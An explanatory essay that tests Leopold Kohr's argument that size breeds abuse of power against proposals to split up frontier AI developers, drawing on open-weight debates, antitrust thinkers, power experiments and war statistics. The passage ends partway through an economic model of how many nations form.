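# Kohr's argument that size itself is the danger, and whether it supports splitting up frontier AI developers

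## What is Kohr's claim, and why is it put to AI?

Leopold Kohr (1909–1994) was an Austrian-born economist and political thinker who held that the size of a society, more than its leaders or doctrines, determines how much harm it does. In *The Breakdown of Nations* (1957), he proposed dividing the great powers into small states. A few companies now build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and some people worry, as Kohr did about great powers, that these companies may become too strong for anyone to check. Whether his argument supports splitting them up depends on what exactly he claimed and on whether these companies resemble large states in the ways that matter to his claim.

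### Kohr and his book

Kohr came from Oberndorf, a village of about 2,000 people near Salzburg. When the American writer Kirkpatrick Sale asked him decades later what had most shaped his theory of size, he said, "Mostly that I was born in a small village." He took degrees in law at Innsbruck and political science at Vienna. The Independent's 1994 *Obituary* records that he then worked as a freelance journalist in the Spanish Civil War. In a foreword to the American edition of Kohr's book, Sale dates Kohr's interest in small self-governing units to his time in Spain, where he saw Catalonia and Aragon running their own affairs and anarchists governing towns such as Caspe as free communes. After Nazi Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Kohr escaped to New York and then moved to Toronto.

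Kohr first published the idea in September 1941, when Germany occupied much of Europe. His article *Disunion Now*, in the American magazine *Commonweal*, argued against people who hoped to end war by uniting the democracies, then the continents, then the world. They liked to point to Switzerland, where German, French and Italian speakers live under one government. Kohr replied that Switzerland is a union of 22 cantons, not of three nationalities. In a union of nationalities, he argued, the German speakers would have dominated because they made up about 70 per cent of the population, whereas a handful of cantons can always outnumber any single one. He wanted the same arrangement for Europe, with 40 or 50 states of similar size and Germany divided into states of seven to ten million people. France, Italy and Russia would have to be divided too, because a Germany divided on its own would reunite.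 He wrote that Europe had laughed at its little states and that "now we are terrorized by their few successors".

Kohr wrote most of the book in his office at Rutgers University over the Christmas recess of 1952. Publishers in America and Britain turned it down. At a lunch in Oxford, he complained to a stranger that publishers could not place him because they had not met a legitimate anarchist in half a century. The stranger was Herbert Read, an anarchist and publisher, who brought the book out in 1957. The *Economist* called it "a maddening little book". About 500 copies reached the United States, where by Sale's account only one periodical noticed it, in a review by one of Kohr's colleagues. His ideas reached more people through his friend E. F. Schumacher, the author of the bestseller *Small Is Beautiful* (1973), who called Kohr "the person who taught me more than anyone else", according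 to the Schumacher Center for New Economics' *Leopold Kohr*. In 1983 he received the Right Livelihood Award for his early inspiration of "the movement for a ...", according to Right Livelihood's *Leopold Kohr*. Kohr's theory seems to have had little hard criticism while it was new, and the responses of admirers and a few irritated reviewers did little to test it.

Kohr states his theory in the book's introduction: "Wherever something is wrong, something is too big." (Many people quote it with "Whenever", which makes it a claim about timing.) He applied it to exploding stars and cancer cells before he came to politics. His political claim is that people who behave decently in small groups will behave badly once they belong to a group that has grown past a certain size. He thought that splitting the group into smaller parts would cure this, and that new leaders, a better ideology or a different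 economic system would not. He liked to illustrate the claim with the prison camps of the Korean War. The authorities at first blamed the riots there on the stubbornness of communists and sent officers in to reason with them. In Kohr's telling, order returned when the authorities broke the compounds up into smaller ones. He offers no figures for this, and smaller compounds are also easier to guard, so the example illustrates his claim more than it supports it.

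The sentence is hard to take seriously as a law of all creation, because plenty of things go wrong from being too small, such as a dose of medicine or a fire brigade. Kohr anticipated the charge of oversimplification and gave a more careful version in a later essay, *Critical Size & The Breakdown of Nations*. He wrote that ideas, leadership and accident do influence history, but only in societies below a critical size. For war, a nation reaches that size when its leaders have reason to think it is stronger than any power that might oppose it. This narrower claim, about power that nobody can check, is the one worth applying to AI.

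Kohr's introduction names Aristotle, St Augustine, the American judge Louis Brandeis and the economist Henry Simons as people who had already defended smallness in one field or another. He thought only his attempt to build a whole philosophy on it was new. Cayley, in *Leopold Kohr*, gives him more credit and thinks he was the first to apply to human society what biologists had worked out about the proper size of animals.

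Nearly all of this concerns states. Kohr mentions labour unions in passing and gives companies one section in the chapter on economics, mostly about efficiency. He argues there that a firm's performance declines beyond a certain size because the person at the top can only oversee so much. He cites American figures from 1919 to 1928 in which manufacturers with under $500,000 invested earned twice the return of those with more than $50 million. He turns to power only towards the end of the section, where he writes that monopoly is to the economy what great power is to politics, and quotes Simons: "Monopoly power must be abused." His remedy is again to make the overgrown enterprise "smaller, mobile, and multiple". But he grants that some industries, such as railways and steel, depend by their nature on large equipment and organisation. Anyone applying Kohr to AI therefore has to ask whether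 training a frontier model is more like running a steelworks or a department store, which he thought absurdly overgrown.

Others have since extended the theory to companies. In his 2011 *Guardian* essay *A Crisis of Bigness*, Kingsnorth applied it to the banks that governments had just rescued and to corporations that he thought were overwhelming democracies. Nobody seems to have written a comparable standard text on AI. Kohr died long before frontier AI developers existed, so the comparison between an AI developer and a great power is an inference from what he wrote.

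### How developers make and run a frontier model

A current AI model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with roughly random values. In training, a program has the model predict what comes next in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the real continuation, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. In later stages, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers and rewards it for solving problems whose solutions a program can check. Nobody writes the resulting abilities by hand. At the end, the developer owns a file of weights.

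To use the model, someone loads that file onto specialised chips, which combine the weights with the user's request and produce an answer piece by piece. Any number of copies can run from the same file, so a developer that doubles its chips can run roughly twice as many copies without any new training. The computing power used for training and running models is called compute. Training each new model takes a huge amount of compute, running it takes an amount that grows with use, and copying the file takes almost none.

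The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed, which means the companies keep the weights private and customers send requests to the companies' servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some of these need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which means the developer also publishes the training data and code. With the weights alone, someone can run and modify a model but cannot repeat the work that produced it.

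Few organisations can do that work, mainly because it costs so much. Models have improved fairly predictably as developers used more compute and data to train them, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by someone who works on AI safety, recalls that hobbyists in 1970s California hoped computers would become small and cheap, which would take them out of large companies' hands. That happened with computers, but AI has so far moved into ever larger data centres, and the author fears that the few parties able to afford them could capture all the economic value AI creates. The costs also limit what outsiders can do with a model they have downloaded. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that smaller laboratories could not use today's open models to start a runaway cycle of self-improvement, because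 the research would still take "tons of compute". The writer discloses working for a company that serves such models.

This may not last. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four futures for the AI market, and in two of them companies need little capital to compete. In one of those two, the cost of training and running capable models drops sharply, more companies catch up, and models become like medicines whose patents have run out. If that happened, there might be no need to split up developers.

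Few companies are at the frontier of AI development in late 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, and they are within a few months of one another, according to *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026). Most of the capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). In the United States, Meta has released open models. In October, the eight highest-ranked models on one widely used leaderboard were all closed, and open models were a few months behind, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised MIT Technology Review's reporting.

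"Splitting up" a developer could mean several things. A court or legislature could divide the company into separate firms. It could leave the company whole but divide the compute by transferring some of its data centres to other owners. Or it could leave both alone and open up access to the models, for example by making the company sell outsiders whatever it uses itself or publish the weights. Kohr did not need these distinctions, because a country that breaks in two divides its land, people and army at once. They matter for AI because two firms made from one could each keep a complete copy of the model but would have to divide the chips.

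### Opposite conclusions from the same facts

In July 2026, a group of technology companies published a letter defending open weights, while American officials were reportedly considering a ban on US companies using Chinese open-weight models. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others had signed it. OpenAI signed later, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Commercial interests were also at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that both open and closed models run on, and some people accused Anthropic, which sells closed models, of wanting a ban to protect its business. Anthropic's chief executive denied this in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), writing that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities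 are a public good. He most feared an authoritarian government having better AI than the United States, whether or not the weights were published.

Behind the commercial quarrel is a real disagreement, because some people distrust any concentration of power over AI, whoever holds it. *Media Monitor* reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent this concentration. Windows on Theory says, "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence." Its reasoning is close to Kohr's, though it doesn't mention him. It argues that checks and balances have let the United States last 250 years without needing its presidents to be saints.

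Others fear the spread of dangerous capabilities more. A company with a closed model can screen requests for help with hacking or biological weapons and shut down the accounts of people who make them. Once a model's weights are public, the company can do neither for people running their own copies, and researchers have found it easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. In September 2026 Anthropic made this case against GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released the month before, calling it a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it.

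The two camps largely agree on the facts. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated in July, as Hedlin reports, that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in their ability to attack and defend computer systems. That is good news for someone worried about concentration, since no company's lead lasts long. Someone worried about spread will see the same short gap as a danger, because anyone with enough hardware may be able to do by next summer whatever the most dangerous closed model can do in this field today, with nobody in a position to stop them.

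Proposals to slow AI down divide people along similar lines. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports critics' view that a slowdown among the largest companies could lock in their lead just as others were trying to catch up. When those companies asked for an antitrust exemption related to pacing their work, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

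Someone can hold both fears at once. Cotra thinks that if AI begins to speed up AI research sharply, a company a few months ahead could gain the power of a state, which she thinks no private company should have. Keeping several companies equally advanced would be one safeguard, but she doubts that anyone could engineer this precisely, and a tighter race would leave each company less room to make its systems safe.

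Kohr would have objected to solving this by letting a careful company win and trusting it, because on his view the company would stop being careful once it had that much power. But he also assumed that small states can do only small harm, whereas people who fear the spread of AI think a small group with a downloaded model could do serious harm.

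## How does the argument from size work?

Kohr sets out his theory of power in the second, third and fourth chapters of *The Breakdown of Nations*, and returns to part of it in the tenth. He doesn't list his premises, but his case for dividing the great powers seems to depend on five claims, and someone could accept some of them and reject others. In the list below, a unit is whatever holds power as one body, such as a state or a company. A unit has critical power when its leaders believe that no available combination of others could punish it.

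1. Opportunity premise: a unit with critical power will in time abuse it, whatever its intentions.
2. Size premise: critical power comes from the size of the unit.
3. Division premise: dividing a unit divides its power among the parts.
4. Containment premise: small units do only small harm, and the harm stays local.
5. Durability premise: the parts stay small after the division.
6. Conclusion: therefore, the way to prevent great abuses of power is to divide the units that have grown too big.

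The labels are not Kohr's, but he asserts each of the claims somewhere in the book.

### Power and opportunity

Kohr begins by observing that the Nazis in Germany, the British in India, the Catholics in France and various princes in Russia and Italy all carried out mass killings, under very different creeds and at very different stages of civilisation. They shared the ability to do it. He then claims the converse: "Everyone having the power will in the end commit the appropriate atrocities." He recognises that this is too strong, since most people with some power over others never massacre anyone, so he qualifies it with a comparison to the atom bomb. Fissionable material explodes only above a critical mass, and he argues that power likewise leads to brutality only above a critical amount, which he defines as "the volume of power that ensures immunity from retaliation".

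Much of Kohr's evidence comes from ordinary life. When he was a boy, a hailstorm broke some of his family's bedroom windowpanes. He was alone in the house and the street was empty, so he smashed many more with pebbles from the garden. His parents blamed the storm until his father found the pebbles on the floor. Kohr concludes that he did it because he thought he would get away with it, and that adults behave better than children mainly because they have fewer such chances. He also quotes a figure from President Truman that about one American bank officer in 300 was found to be crooked in 1951. This is odd evidence for his case, because bank officers are around other people's money every day, and on these numbers 299 in 300 either resisted or never got caught. Kohr could reply that a banker who faces audits doesn't have critical power, but then the figure isn't evidence for the premise either.

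Kohr argues that even a good leader could not simply stay good, because power changes what people think is wrong. He proposes a "law of diminishing sensitivity", modelled on the economists' law of diminishing utility, under which each further crime troubles the perpetrators and the public less than the one before. Executioners with a few victims hold some sort of trial and feel an urge to apologise, but with thousands of victims they have no time for either and begin to take pride in efficient work. On this account, the ideology that excuses the killing results from the killing, so a new ideology or new leaders would not help much.

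Kohr thought people could not resist critical power once they held it, but could decide beforehand not to hold it, as Ulysses had himself chained to the mast before his ship reached the sirens. Because "in the end" sets no deadline, a great power that has behaved well for fifty years is not a counterexample to his premise. This makes the premise harder to refute but also less useful as a forecast.

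### What makes power critical

Critical power is relative, so the same army might have it on one continent and lack it on another. For war, Kohr's test is whether a nation's power exceeds "the sum of power available to any possible combination of opponents". He measures power by population, because he thinks all social power ultimately comes from individual members. The size premise is that, other things being equal, "the most powerful society will be the one with the largest population". He adds that critical power rarely builds up inside a small society, because its members pull in too many different directions, whereas in a large one the pressure of numbers can overwhelm those differences.

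Kohr lists several things that can make a society stronger or weaker than its headcount alone would make it. People who live close together form a more powerful society than the same number spread thinly. A society also becomes more powerful as administration and technology quicken the pace of life. He compares this to a theatre that has enough exits for a crowd at walking pace. If the crowd moves twice as fast, the exits fail just as they would if the crowd had doubled. Organisation gets more out of the same number of people, which is how a well-organised minority can dominate a majority. Distance weakens a society's power. Britain was enormously powerful in Europe, he writes, but "only a ripple" in its American colonies 3,000 miles away.

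Suppose a hypothetical state of 60 million people faces rivals with 80 million between them. By population alone, it falls short of critical power. If better organisation makes each of its people as effective as one and a half of its rivals', it has the strength of 90 million people, which is more than its rivals have. If it then has to fight so far from home that only half its strength arrives, that figure falls to 45 million, and it is weaker than its rivals again.

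Kohr expected most of these differences to even out as societies reached the same level of development, leaving population as what matters. Without that expectation, the size premise is much weaker. It is also hard to apply to companies. Even a very large company employs few people compared with a state's population, so nearly all of its power would have to come from what Kohr treated as temporary multipliers.

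The holder of power must also believe in its own strength. Kohr thought the United States had been the greatest physical power on earth since before the First World War, but had not behaved like one outside its own hemisphere because it had not yet acquired the state of mind that goes with such power, though he expected it to. Leaders can also misjudge their strength. Kohr thought the Franco-Prussian War broke out because each side decided at the same time that it was the stronger. He insisted that belief is secondary, since enough power will sooner or later produce it. But the role of belief makes his theory hard to test, because he can say that a great power that keeps the peace doesn't yet know its strength, and that a weaker one that attacks overrated itself.

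One of Kohr's own examples raises a different problem for the size premise. He thinks prison guards are so often brutal because they nearly always have critical power over their captives. But a guard in a prison of fifty has about as much power over a prisoner as a guard in a prison of five thousand, because the power comes from the guard's position. Kohr accepts that some professions carry critical power by their nature, and thinks the bulk of large societies is more dangerous. He may be right, but size would still be only one source of critical power among several, and division would help only where size is the source.

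### Two remedies

If abuse happens because one unit outweighs everyone who might punish it, the obvious ways to prevent it are to strengthen the punishers or shrink the unit, and Kohr considers both.

The usual approach is to strengthen the punishers. Kohr thinks this works well enough in small communities, where a modest police force can match any crowd. In a large society, he thinks it is difficult because a big-city crowd can grow too large for any police force to handle, and dangerous because a force that could handle it would have critical power of its own. The citizens would have exchanged riots for "the subtler atrocities of a police state". He makes the same point about the United States in the 1950s, which was containing the Soviet Union by building up equal strength. Kohr thought the explosion might just as easily come from the American side, because "power is safe in nobody's hands".

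The small states could also restore the balance by uniting until they matched the big one. This is a form of levelling up, which means strengthening the weaker units instead of dividing the strong one. Kohr concedes that it could work in theory, but he thinks a balance between a few huge blocks would be so clumsy that "every slightest tug or twitch would threaten its existence". He compares it to a pair of scales. Someone can correct a tilt by moving a pebble if the scales hold many little weights, but if they hold a few great blocks, there may be no block of the right weight, or nobody strong enough to move it.

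So he settles on division: "Instead of fusing the small, let us dismember the big."

### Dividing an imaginary world

Kohr offers little argument for the division premise. He hardly needs one for states, because a soldier, a taxpayer or a field can only be on one side of a new border.

A hypothetical world of five states shows how the remedy would work. One state has 90 million people and the other four have 20 million each, and all five are equally dense, well organised and close together. The large state has critical power, because the other four have only 80 million people between them and could not stop it even if they joined forces. If it were divided into six states of 15 million, the largest states left would be the four with 20 million, and each of those would face 150 million other people. The last row of the table shows what happens if the medium states are broken up as well, so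 that every state has 10 million.

| States in the world | People in a largest state | People everywhere else | Does it have critical power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 90 million, four of 20 million | 90 million | 80 million | Yes |
| Six of 15 million, four of 20 million | 20 million | 150 million | No |
| Seventeen of 10 million | 10 million | 160 million | No |

Measured by population, a state outweighs all the others combined only if it has more than half of the world's people, which here means more than 85 million. So at most one state can pass the test at a time, and in a world with two equal great powers, none does. Kohr thought that several great powers could be dangerous at once, so he must have been assuming that leaders overestimate themselves or that their opponents fail to combine.

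In his plan for Europe, Kohr first breaks up France, Britain, Italy and Germany. He then argues that the medium-sized states of Spain, Poland, Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia and Romania must be broken up too, because they would be the new great powers among so many fragments. Their "sub-critical mass would have become critical", and dividing the others would have achieved nothing. This doesn't follow by his own test. A state of 20 million that faces 150 million does not have critical power, and breaking up its neighbour has not made it any stronger.

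His worry makes more sense if the 150 million don't act together. A state of 20 million is stronger than any one of the new states of 15 million, and if the others stay out, it can conquer a neighbour unpunished. Kohr thinks Napoleon and Hitler started this way, attacking only those they could safely beat and growing with each conquest. In the imaginary world, a state of 20 million that absorbed five of the new states, one at a time, would have 95 million people against 75 million, which is critical power by the strictest test. In a world of seventeen equal states, an aggressor would need eight conquests to get that far, and would have to beat an equal first.

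Kohr's argument therefore requires units to be roughly equal as much as it requires them to be small, because breaking up only the biggest unit lets the next biggest take its place. The same is presumably true of companies. If a court split the leading AI developer but left its nearest rivals whole, it would change which company led and might not do much else.

### Small wars and weak dictators

Kohr thinks the choice between large and small states is "not between crime and virtue but between big crime and small crime". As an example of small crime, he describes a medieval war in which the Duke of Tyrol attacks the Margrave of Bavaria because somebody has stolen a horse. Two weeks later, one person is dead and six are wounded, the soldiers have captured a village and drunk the wine at the inn, and one side pays the other a hundred thalers. Most of Europe never hears about it. Kohr gives no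 date or source for this war and seems to intend it as a typical example.

Kohr claims that conflicts between small states do little damage and don't spread. To illustrate the second point, he imagines two customs officials brawling on the bridge over the Rhine between Strasbourg and Kehl. When Alsace and Baden were separate states, the worst that could follow was a war between the two. Once they belong to France and Germany, the same brawl can draw in people from Corsica and the Baltic coast who have nothing to do with it.

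Kohr applies the same argument to tyrants. A dictator can draw only on the strength of the country he rules, so the dictator of a small state has little protection and must either govern tolerably or expect to be hanged. Kohr imagines that Hitler's putsch of 1923 had succeeded and made him dictator of Bavaria alone, and thinks the neighbouring states could have coped with him. His real example is Huey Long, the political boss of Louisiana, whose power stopped at the state line. He compares the American states to a mattress with independent springs, in which a weight on one spring leaves the others alone. But Louisiana was also subject to a federal government, so it is hard to tell how much of Long's containment was due to the state's small size.

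The containment premise depends on a unit's capacity for harm growing with its size. Kohr joked about a possible exception, writing that Switzerland and Liechtenstein would stay harmless unless they learned to make atom bombs out of pebbles.

Kohr briefly concedes that small states would eventually combine again, but he thinks this could take centuries, as the rise of the present great powers did. He relies on a federal government to keep the states apart, with "an easy margin of strength" over any one of them or even several together. This government looks a lot like the strong controller he had already rejected. He would presumably answer that it would need little strength to outweigh small states, so it would be weak by the standards of a great power. But he defines critical power as relative, so a federal government that its members cannot resist has critical power over all of them.

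### Monopolies and labour unions

At the end of the fourth chapter, Kohr extends the argument to private power. State lines could contain a politician like Long, but nothing confined American unions and businesses to a single state. He is hardest on John L. Lewis, the coal miners' leader, writing that Lewis's frown could mean a cold winter for 165 million people. Unions had grown so large because employers had, and he thought giant unions would be necessary as long as there were giant enterprises to balance. In his view, this levelling up left the public at the mercy of both.

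Kohr proposed that all private economic power end at state boundaries, while goods still crossed them freely. There would still be strikes, but each would be local. Workers would do no worse, because their employers would have shrunk along with their unions. He doesn't say who would enforce this. It would presumably take a national government strong enough to overrule every large company and union in the country.

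A company also differs from a great power in having a government above it, as Kohr points out. He writes that competition keeps a businessman's power too low to do damage, but that monopolists escape competition and misbehave "until checked by another power, the power of government drawing from still larger size". A monopolist that knows a government can still punish it has a good deal of power but not critical power. If this carries over to AI, the opportunity premise applies to a developer only once its leaders have reason to think that no government could or would punish them.

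### Other grounds for distrusting big units

People have distrusted large companies and concentrated power for reasons that don't depend on Kohr's premises. Someone who finds the opportunity premise too strong might still want to split up the AI developers for one of these reasons, or might conclude that a different remedy is needed.

Louis Brandeis (1913), whom Kohr cites on the inefficiency of very large firms, wrote in *Other People's Money* that size may become "noxious by reason of the means through which it was attained", or by how its owners use it. His example was the New Haven railroad in New England. Between 1899 and 1913 its track shrank slightly, from 2,017 miles to 1,997, while its capital liabilities rose from about $80 million to $426 million. It spent more than $200 million buying into some 121 other companies, practically all of them illegally by his account. He wanted anyone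 proposing such a combination to have to justify it. But he praised the Burlington railroad, which its founder had built up patiently and honestly, and which by 1901 had 7,912 miles of line, about four times as much as the New Haven. Kohr would have considered the Burlington more dangerous because it was larger.

Historians disagree about how far Brandeis objected to size as such. ITIF (2022), a think tank that stresses the efficiency of large firms, quotes Thomas McCraw's view that for Brandeis bigness was itself "a sign of prior sinning", because he believed no business could become big by legitimate means. Brandeis's admiration for the Burlington counts against this reading. Adelstein, in *The Last Autonomist*, connects him with judges who thought that the market, left to itself, makes firms too large, and who wanted direct limits on their growth. That view is closer to Kohr's, as is Brandeis's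 1911 remark that a corporation, efficient or not, can be too big for people "who desire to be free" to tolerate.

Wu (2018), in *The Curse of Bigness*, quotes that remark and tries to revive the outlook behind it. On Wu's reading, Brandeis cared most about the kind of life people could lead, and thought that nobody who depends on "the arbitrary will of another" for a living is free. Wu adds that the people who wrote democratic constitutions set out to limit governments and did not foresee private companies with comparable power. He wants nobody to have "unaccountable influence", and he favours break-ups partly for a practical reason that resembles Kohr's objection to policemen. A regulator has to keep watching a giant company that is left whole, whereas a break-up more or less enforces itself. But Wu treats smallness as a means of preventing unaccountable influence, and he does not require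 firms to be small. He suggests a ban on mergers that would leave an industry with fewer than four major firms, which would still allow four very large ones.

Kohr's friend Schumacher took a milder view of size. He had spent two decades as an economist at Britain's National Coal Board, a huge state enterprise. In *Small Is Beautiful* he argued that people need small groups for some purposes and large structures for others, and that a large organisation can work well if it consists of small units that mostly run themselves. A company could follow this advice without splitting up.

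Ivan Illich, an Austrian Catholic priest who wrote in the 1970s, applied the idea of a threshold to technology. According to Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, he thought that some tools help people up to a point and then reshape the world so that people cannot do without them. Cars let people travel further, but then cities spread out to suit cars and walking became impractical. He called this a "radical monopoly" and proposed capping vehicle speeds at 15 miles an hour so that bicycles would remain useful. Breaking up a carmaker would not have solved the problem, since ten small carmakers can fill a city with cars as well as one big one. If people came to depend on AI in this way, they would probably do so whether five companies supplied it or fifty, so a government that agreed with Illich would have to limit the tool itself.

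James Madison, one of the main framers of the American constitution, feared concentrated power as much as Kohr did but drew nearly the opposite conclusion about size. In Federalist 10 (1787), he argued that a large republic is safer than a small one because it contains so many competing interests that no single one can easily form a majority and oppress the rest. In Federalist 51, he proposed dividing the government's power among branches whose members' ambitions would lead them to resist one another. This offers an answer to Kohr's fear of a strong police force, since a government can be strong enough to control others and still be unable to abuse its power if its parts have to agree before it acts. Kohr admired this arrangement in democracies, but when he rejected a stronger controlling power, he wrote as though the controller would always act as a single body.

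In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to object to great power even when nobody abuses it. He defines freedom as non-domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to consider the other's interests. A kind slave owner may never interfere, but the slave still lives by the owner's permission. Pettit's objection therefore doesn't need the opportunity premise. Someone who trusted the head of an AI company completely could still object to living at that person's mercy. Pettit describes two ways to end domination. The weaker party can gain enough power to defend itself, or the law can stop the stronger party from interfering at will. He mostly prefers the law, as long as citizens can challenge what the authorities do. Smaller units would not be enough for him, since the only employer in a village can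 dominate the people who work there.

Of these writers, only Kohr, and Brandeis in his stronger statements, argue that the units themselves must be small. Wu, Madison and Pettit argue that power must be answerable, and dividing it is only one way to achieve that. Cosmos Institute takes this second view of AI: "Freedom has never depended on power being small." It proposes that medical licensing bodies, insurers and public purchasers each refuse AI tools that fall short of their standards, so that developers have to satisfy many authorities at once. But it concedes that such checks would leave a handful of developers in control of the most powerful models. Kohr would probably reply that the checks restrain a developer only while it still needs those bodies' approval.

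## Does the evidence on states and people support it?

Kohr argued mostly from anecdotes. Since he wrote, psychologists have tested how people behave when they have power over others, and political scientists have counted wars and deaths and studied how small countries govern themselves. Their work bears mainly on his opportunity premise, that anyone who holds critical power will eventually abuse it, and on his size premise, that such power comes from the size of the unit.

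### What people do with power over others

Dishonest people may be keener to get power, so corruption among officials doesn't prove that power corrupts. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning power at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) did so in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, making leaders of 162 of their 478 participants, who were business students in Switzerland. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how much real money to pay themselves and their followers. They could keep the default, which gave them slightly more than each follower, even out the payments, or take an extra 50 points and reduce the followers' combined payment by 60. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some also had a fourth option, which gave them an extra 150 points and reduced the followers' combined payment by 180. The table shows the estimated chance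 that a leader chose one of the two antisocial options.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In the experiment, giving leaders more power led to more abuse. Nobody could punish any of the leaders, so by Kohr's definition they all had critical power, yet most of those with a single follower behaved decently. The experiment shows that abuse becomes more likely as the opportunities for it grow, but not that there is a threshold above which everyone abuses their power.

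The effect of having more followers is also hard to interpret. The experimenters kept the followers' total loss the same, so when a leader took the extra 50 points, a single follower lost 60 points but three followers lost only 20 each. Some leaders may have found it easier to take a little from several people than a lot from one.

Kohr said that power corrupts "in the end", and a single decision can't test that. In their second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues had 168 leaders make fifteen decisions each. Beforehand, they asked everyone what a responsible leader would do, and only 3 per cent chose the antisocial option. All the leaders started with one follower. After five rounds, 72 of them received two more followers, and after ten rounds the same 72 also received the very antisocial option. Among leaders who had originally rejected antisocial choices, 47 per cent of those who stayed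 at one follower never made one in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those who gained power.

The extra followers made less difference than the more lucrative option. The estimated probability that a leader would behave antisocially in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 per cent after the leader gained followers, which could be due to chance, and then to 39 per cent after the leader gained the more lucrative option. This fits poorly with a theory about size, since the number of followers is the experiment's closest equivalent to the size of a unit. Leaders who kept one follower throughout didn't behave worse over time, although they could exploit that person fifteen times with impunity. Kohr's law of diminishing sensitivity predicts that they would, but one laboratory session may be too short for the effect to appear.

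Kohr allowed that some people need more power than others before they turn bad, and the experiment partly supports this. Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but gaining power affected them as much as it affected the others. The effect of power was more than twice as strong in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low. Mead et al. (2018) proposed that power corrupts by making people feel entitled, particularly people with high testosterone. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes how they tested this on 206 people. The researchers told every participant that they had the best leadership score but made only half of them "boss" of a group task, so the two halves differed in power but not in how much praise they received.

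Other researchers have failed to replicate some well-known findings about power. Bendahan and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Adam Galinsky and others, in which people who recalled having power became worse at seeing someone else's point of view. Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated the experiment at about twenty universities for *Many Labs 3* (2016) and found almost no effect. In a 2010 study of 42 people, Dana Carney and colleagues reported that testosterone rose in those who held expansive "power poses". Five years later, Eva Ranehill and colleagues found no such change in a study of 200 people.

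The best-known study concerns prison guards, one of Kohr's own examples. In 1971, Philip Zimbardo of Stanford University had students play guards and prisoners, and he stopped the study after six days because the guards had become cruel. Archive recordings later showed that the organisers had coached the guards to be tough. When Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran a similar study for the BBC three decades later, without the coaching, the guards were reluctant to use their power and the prisoners overthrew them. But the BBC guards knew that millions would watch them, so they had less immunity than real guards often have.

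### Large states and war

The evidence on states supports the size premise well. In *Power* (2020), a chapter of *Population and Politics*, the political scientists John Gerring and Wouter Veenendaal compare countries and find that those with more people tend to have larger economies, more soldiers, higher military spending and heavier navies. They think there is little doubt that size brings power. But differences in organisation and technology, which Kohr thought were temporary, can last a long time. In the Opium War of 1839–42, Britain, with about 27 million people, defeated China, with about 400 million.

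Powerful states also fight more wars. Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) examined pairs of states between 1816 and 1965 and found that war was more likely if at least one of the pair was a major power. However, war was less likely if one state was far stronger than the other. Kohr's theory seems to predict the opposite, since a state is safest attacking a neighbour that can't hit back. Kohr could answer that weak states often give in without a fight, so counting wars misses much of the abuse.

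The deadliest wars support Kohr's argument. The two world wars account for well over half of all battle deaths in wars between states since 1816, and only great powers could have fought them. The decades after 1945 also partly resemble the world of many little wars that he described. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 191 in 2005. *The Frequency of Wars* (Peter, 2011), a post on Peter's investment blog, discusses research by Joseph Hewitt showing that the percentage of countries at war in a given year tended to rise over that period. Peter adds that the number of dead fell, that many other measures improved, and that the increase in the number of countries explains much of the upward trend. But most of the new countries came out of overseas empires, and the United States and China did not shrink, so the breakup of great powers can't explain the fall in deaths. Nuclear weapons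 may have made the great powers more careful.

The evidence on whether larger countries have more civil war is mixed. Gerring and Veenendaal (2020), in *Civil Conflict*, studied battle deaths between 1946 and 2009 and found that they rose with population up to a point and then fell. They suggest that people in a larger country have less in common, but that rebels are less willing to take on a powerful state. *Population Size, Per Capita Income, and the Risk of Civil War* reports that the usual worldwide link between population and civil war disappears after controlling for lasting differences between countries and for events that affect every country in a given year, but that the link remains in Sub-Saharan Africa. Raleigh and Hegre (2009), in *Population Size, Concentration, and Civil War*, found that violence in 14 Central African countries clustered in large concentrations of people far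 from the capital, such as the eastern provinces of the Democratic Republic of Congo. Distance from the government may matter there as much as the number of people.

### When countries break up

In *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, the economists Alesina and Spolaore (2000) model why breaking up countries might lead to more conflict. They imagine the world's people spread evenly along a line, where those who live near each other want similar things. Each country pays the same fixed cost, *K*, for its government. People in a large country each pay less, but more of them live far from the government and dislike what it does. The number *g* measures how much they mind.

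People then meet in random pairs to divide something worth *e* to each of them. Compatriots always share it peacefully. Foreigners come into conflict with probability *p*, and whoever's country spends more on defence gets the larger share. If people choose borders by majority vote, the number of countries will be about

N = √((g − pe) / 2K).

As the world becomes more dangerous, the number of countries falls. People then want to belong to large countries, where they will meet fewer foreigners and can share the cost of defence among more taxpayers.

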